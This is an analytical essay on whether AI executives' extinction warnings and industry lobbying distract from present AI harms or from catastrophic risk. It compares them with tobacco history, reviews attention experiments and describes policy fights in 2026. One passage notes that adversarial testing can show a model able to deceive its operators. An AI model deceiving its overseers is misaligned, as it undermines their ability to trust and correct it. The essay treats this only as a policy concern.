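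In one respect AI companies have more power over research than tobacco companies ever had, because outside researchers can study the most capable AI models only on terms the companies set, whereas anyone could buy cigarettes and study them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work that lists control of data and computing power among the industry's means of influence.

### Measured deaths and a forecast

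The largest difference is in the evidence of harm. The 1964 committee had 25 case-control studies. Across them, the odds of lung cancer were more than five times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. The committee also had seven cohort studies, which follow groups of smokers and non-smokers over time. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, smokers in those studies died of lung cancer at almost 11 times the rate of non-smokers. Both kinds of study counted illness and death that had already happened.

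Extinction risk is a forecast and can't be studied in the way smoking's harms were, so doubting it is not in itself dishonest, as doubting those harms became. But a government that waited for evidence as good as the evidence on tobacco would wait until it was too late to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which uses tobacco as one of its case studies, recommends that policymakers draw on modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. That seems right, though these methods can show that a model is able to deceive its operators without showing how likely it is to kill everyone.

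The other big difference is what executives say about the dangers of their products. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, promised that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product harmed customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk has warned that AI could "go Terminator", but neither has stopped developing AI.

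*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, opens with the Plaza Hotel meeting. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite lesson from tobacco's history to Tegmark's. Tobacco firms answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and he points out that Meta and YouTube still do this when accused of designing addictive products. He argues that AI executives instead publicize the threat of a future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. He notes that in September 2023 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules in the United States.

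Kayser-Bril's account explains the executives' public statements better than a simple tobacco analogy, but it explains less well who started the alarm. He presents the March 2023 letter as a call from executives who then ignored it, but Tegmark's own institute organised it, and it asked the companies to halt their most valuable work. Kayser-Bril also thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story than that they secretly agreed on one. He has no internal documents either, and the case against the tobacco companies relied on such documents.

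### The chief executive who wants to stop

Tegmark has another explanation for why executives warn of disaster and carry on. He told the Guardian that if the head of a tobacco company came to feel that the work was wrong, the company would replace them. In his view, AI executives are stuck in the same way, so safety can come first only if the government sets standards "for everybody". He had made a similar point eight months earlier in *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*, when he explained to Milmo why nobody had paused.

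This argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Suppose a chief executive sincerely believes that the next model could be catastrophic. If the company stopped alone, it would lose its investors and customers but hardly reduce the danger, because a rival would build much the same model a few months later. The board can see this too, and may sincerely prefer that a worried company lead the field rather than a careless one. Every company therefore continues, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. A rule that binds them all removes the penalty for stopping. The same executive might still lobby against a particular bill that would burden one company more than its rivals, which would delay regulation without anyone lying about the risk.

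Tobacco offers a partial test. In the early 1990s senior managers at Philip Morris seriously discussed leaving the cigarette business, but decided to improve the company's image instead.

The argument is better at explaining why companies don't stop building AI than why people start. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and then launched xAI, though no board was forcing him to. He has said that he wants to prevent human extinction, presumably reasoning that others would build the technology anyway. He may be sincere, but the same reasoning would justify almost anyone founding an AI company.

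The condition "everybody" is also harder to meet for AI than for cigarettes. A country that restricts smoking protects its own people whatever other countries do. If the danger is extinction, a single company outside the rules could be enough to cause it, and even a law that bound every American developer would not cover Chinese ones.

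## Which risk is the distraction?

Governments will impose binding rules on every AI company only if they think the danger justifies them. Many of the industry's critics think it doesn't, and believe that talk of extinction benefits the companies. Tegmark disagrees and believes the companies gain when that talk stops.

### Three charges against the companies

In June 2023 Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a journal article written in reply, quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

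Other critics made similar complaints that year. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction story a diversion, spread by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with "immediate" and "tangible" risks.

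These complaints combine three charges, which the essayist Scott Alexander separates to attack them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The simplest is that extinction warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails."

The charge closest to Tegmark's own is that the warnings hide present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that executives raised the alarm just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The remaining charge, which Alexander considers the most popular, is that the warnings lead to rules that shut out competitors. If a product is that dangerous, governments may trust only a few large companies with it.

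The charges are hard to reconcile. A company needs strict rules to shut out rivals, but would rather have none if it is hiding its present harms. It could want strict licensing for future models and no rules for the products it sells today, but most critics describe a simpler plan.

Gebru uses "regulatory capture" in another sense, to mean capture through weak rules. She told Goodman in October 2026 (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*) that executives were trying to escape liability under existing laws by marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". She and Tegmark disagree about whether AI might kill everyone, but both think the companies use voluntary promises to avoid binding law.

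### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, rebuilt the usual distraction argument from what critics had said in the media. Their version starts from four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- Hype and investment increase.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
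- Political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.

A second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at FLI, so the paper comes partly from Tegmark's side of the dispute. Uuk and his co-authors find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both. On the executives, they reply that these people were already powerful and that bosses in other industries, including tobacco, have usually played risks down. They add that companies do respond to present harms that hurt their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. On legislation, they note that Governor Newsom signed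 several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

Their objection about how companies frame the debate has held up least well. They found little evidence that companies consistently steered discussion toward future risks, but by September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies were steering it that way in the same week. The reconstruction is also stricter than necessary, because a critic can drop three of the four effects and still have an argument.

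They answer the second premise by arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, so concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. They allow for some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. But if this argument works against Gebru, it also works against Tegmark, since adding privacy and jobs to the agenda in Seoul need not have taken attention away from extinction risk.

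### Whether concern for one risk lowers concern for the other

Both arguments hold only if attention to one risk reduces attention to the other and the industry gains from that shift.

Calling one risk a distraction also assumes that another matters more. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. If that rules out extinction, any time officials spend on it is wasted, whoever profits. If the chance of extinction is even a few per cent, that time is hard to call a diversion. Studies of attention can test whether focusing on one risk takes attention away from the other, but they can't settle which risk matters more.

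Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second began on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third followed in June with 4,800 Americans. Three groups each saw five headlines with short lead texts on one subject, either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

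Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table gives the main effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The P-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, and the researchers corrected it for testing many hypotheses at once. P-values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

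| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
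| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also went up, though only one clearly. If worrying about existential risks distracted ordinary readers from immediate ones, as the usual argument claims, most of those estimates should have gone down.

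The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just misses significance after correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it, but that wasn't an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement in each category and earlier participants rated only one. Even if the drop is real, it may not mean that people cared less. Participants rated how significant an outcome would be if it occurred, and someone who had just read about the end of humanity may well have scored a biased hiring system lower by comparison.

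The experiments could also have tested whether present harms distract people from extinction, as Tegmark's claim implies, since one group read only about immediate risks. If they do, that group should have rated existential risks lower than the control group did. The article's main text doesn't report this comparison because Hoes and Gilardi set out to test the opposite claim, but their data are public, so anyone could run it. They found that participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones to begin with, so ordinary people may not dwell on extinction even without lobbying.

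Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to a University of Zurich press release. That is fair for the public, but the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, on a rating scale that let them score every risk high. A minister at a two-day summit has to leave some risks off the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggested that extinction talk might distract regulators, the public and AI researchers, and Hoes and Gilardi tested only the public.

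The record for governments is more mixed. In the autumn of 2023, when talk of extinction was near its first peak, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud and job losses. GZERO Media's *ok doomer* judged that the order did more about AI's immediate challenges than the Bletchley Declaration, which came out the same week. Congress has repeatedly stalled a bipartisan bill on children's online safety, including during years when few members talked about extinction. These cases suggest that governments can act on both kinds of risk or on neither. The trade-off was more real at the summits, because each new topic took time away from safety. Even so, the ministers in Seoul wrote about severe risks in more detail than their predecessors had.

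### Who gains from the exchange

Tegmark has answered the usual argument that extinction risk is the distraction. He told The Guardian that it would be "quite 4D chess" for someone like Sam Altman to avoid regulation by announcing that AI might kill everyone and then getting campaigners to sound the alarm. Most companies that want to avoid regulation say their products are safe.

This is a good reply to the charge that warnings are a trick for avoiding rules. It doesn't answer the charge that companies want rules their rivals can't afford, and it does little to answer the charge that talk of danger helps sell AI, since an executive can benefit from the publicity without having planned it.

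He also compared ignoring extinction risk with ignoring climate change because a hurricane is coming this year. The comparison works for people who already accept both dangers, but the editors of Nature and their allies don't regard extinction as a slow, well-documented trend like global warming, so to them he is assuming what he has to prove. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about Seoul. He agreed with the British minister Michelle Donelan that governments can deal with both kinds of harm, and the Seoul agenda, which ranged from privacy breaches to catastrophe, was at least on paper an attempt to do so.

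In the interview, Tegmark was pleased that FLI's 2023 letter had made it respectable to worry, and mentioned that even a man at his gas station now feared "AI replacing us". That sounds at least as much like a fear about jobs as a fear of extinction, so it fits Hoes and Gilardi's results better than it fits either distraction argument.

The executives' public statements don't show a single industry position. Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, both signed the 2023 extinction statement, according to Popular Science. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI unit, said the world must treat AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis, and he included the existential threat from superintelligent systems among those risks (interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*).

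Meta took the other side. LeCun ridiculed the idea, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, doubted "futuristic" predictions and wanted full attention on current problems. Gomez of Cohere was on the same side. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether, if an AI tried to wipe humans out, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

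Clegg and Gomez were using the critics' own argument. A company representative who asks officials to concentrate on today's problems is doing something close to what Tegmark means by distraction, and Meta outspent the leading AI laboratories on lobbying in late 2026. The critics' suspicions fit Anthropic better, because it warns loudly and favours regulation it can accept. Each argument could therefore be partly true of different companies.

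Both could also be partly true of OpenAI alone. Altman warned the public about extinction while his company resisted strict rules in the EU and California, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, the split goes back to at least 2017. That year, an adviser hired by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, and Brockman kept asking how it would help the company raise money and win.

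None of this requires an elaborate scheme, since a company can employ both people who are frightened of AI and people whose job is to fight a particular bill, without the two groups coordinating. OpenAI's lobbyists did resist rules, but they could hardly have been hiding a danger that their chief executive was describing in public. The case therefore supports Tegmark's claim that lobbying delayed regulation more than his claim that it distracted the world from extinction risk.

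Few people published direct replies to what Tegmark said in Seoul. The Guardian put the critics' standard accusation to him in the interview, and some commenters online repeated it afterwards. A few argued that campaigners like him were helping the large companies by asking for rules that small firms couldn't afford to follow. He didn't address that argument in the interview, and an "FDA for AI" probably would favour companies that can pay for lengthy approvals. He would presumably accept fewer competitors if that prevented companies from building something lethal.

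### The warnings of September 2026

The dispute became much more public when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk soon said they agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

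*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) sets out and criticises Amodei's essay, which made three proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as employees. Laboratories in democratic countries would commit to common rules. The governments of those countries would seek an agreement with China. Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", as Tegmark had in 2023.

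This is good evidence for Tegmark's view that executives want to stop but can't do so alone, though it weakens his claim that the industry plays down extinction risk, at least as of 2026.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and wasn't worried enough to delay that. His most practical objection is that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply to join them, and if the industry pays evaluators matching salaries, they are hardly independent. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Tegmark wants government standards for a similar reason.

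It is easier to check whether the warnings worked as advertising. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When the companies pay for advertising, then, they mostly sell convenience. Investors might still find danger exciting, but Lennard, a critic of the industry, noted that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings. That suggests the warnings didn't initially work as a sales pitch, though a few days of share prices prove little about the long run.

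Alexander argues against a corporate plot mainly by pointing to who else is worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, a wider category than extinction alone. People have also given up money to issue warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.

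The Abdallas found so much technology industry money in university departments that researchers there seem less independent than Alexander implies. His evidence is otherwise strong and makes a conspiracy very unlikely. But several of the critics don't allege one, and sincere warnings can still be profitable. Seymour and Karpf both accept that the people giving the warnings mean what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sale "intentional or not". Alexander's evidence helps Tegmark explain why executives would give warnings that go against their own interests, but it also makes it harder for him to portray the industry as united in wanting silence.

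President Trump was the most open opponent of new rules that month. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported that on 14 September he denounced a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers", mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and warned that only China was happy about it. He treated people who fear extinction and people who object to a nearby data centre as one enemy, though the two groups had spent three years accusing each other of helping the industry.

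Trump's attack counts against a simple version of Tegmark's argument, because he was rejecting what three of the industry's best-known executives had just asked for. Lobbying may still have shaped his view, since companies that oppose regulation often cite the race with China, and many investors wanted what he wanted. But he also had his own reasons, including the size of the American lead.

Congress has been slow mostly for reasons other than distraction. Senator Rick Scott asked in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) whether a body that couldn't balance a budget would really "get AI done". Amodei had compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

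Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) shows that campaigners don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms. The digital rights group, known for opposing AI in surveillance and warfare, distrusted the executives but still wanted strict regulation, both because of the harm the companies had already done and to prevent more.

On 29 September Trump announced voluntary safety standards at the White House, with Amodei, Musk, Brockman and other executives beside him. Gebru called the result regulatory capture, and Tegmark had asked for binding standards. By then extinction risk had more attention in Washington than at any time since Tegmark spoke in Seoul, so a lack of attention can't be the only thing holding back strict rules.
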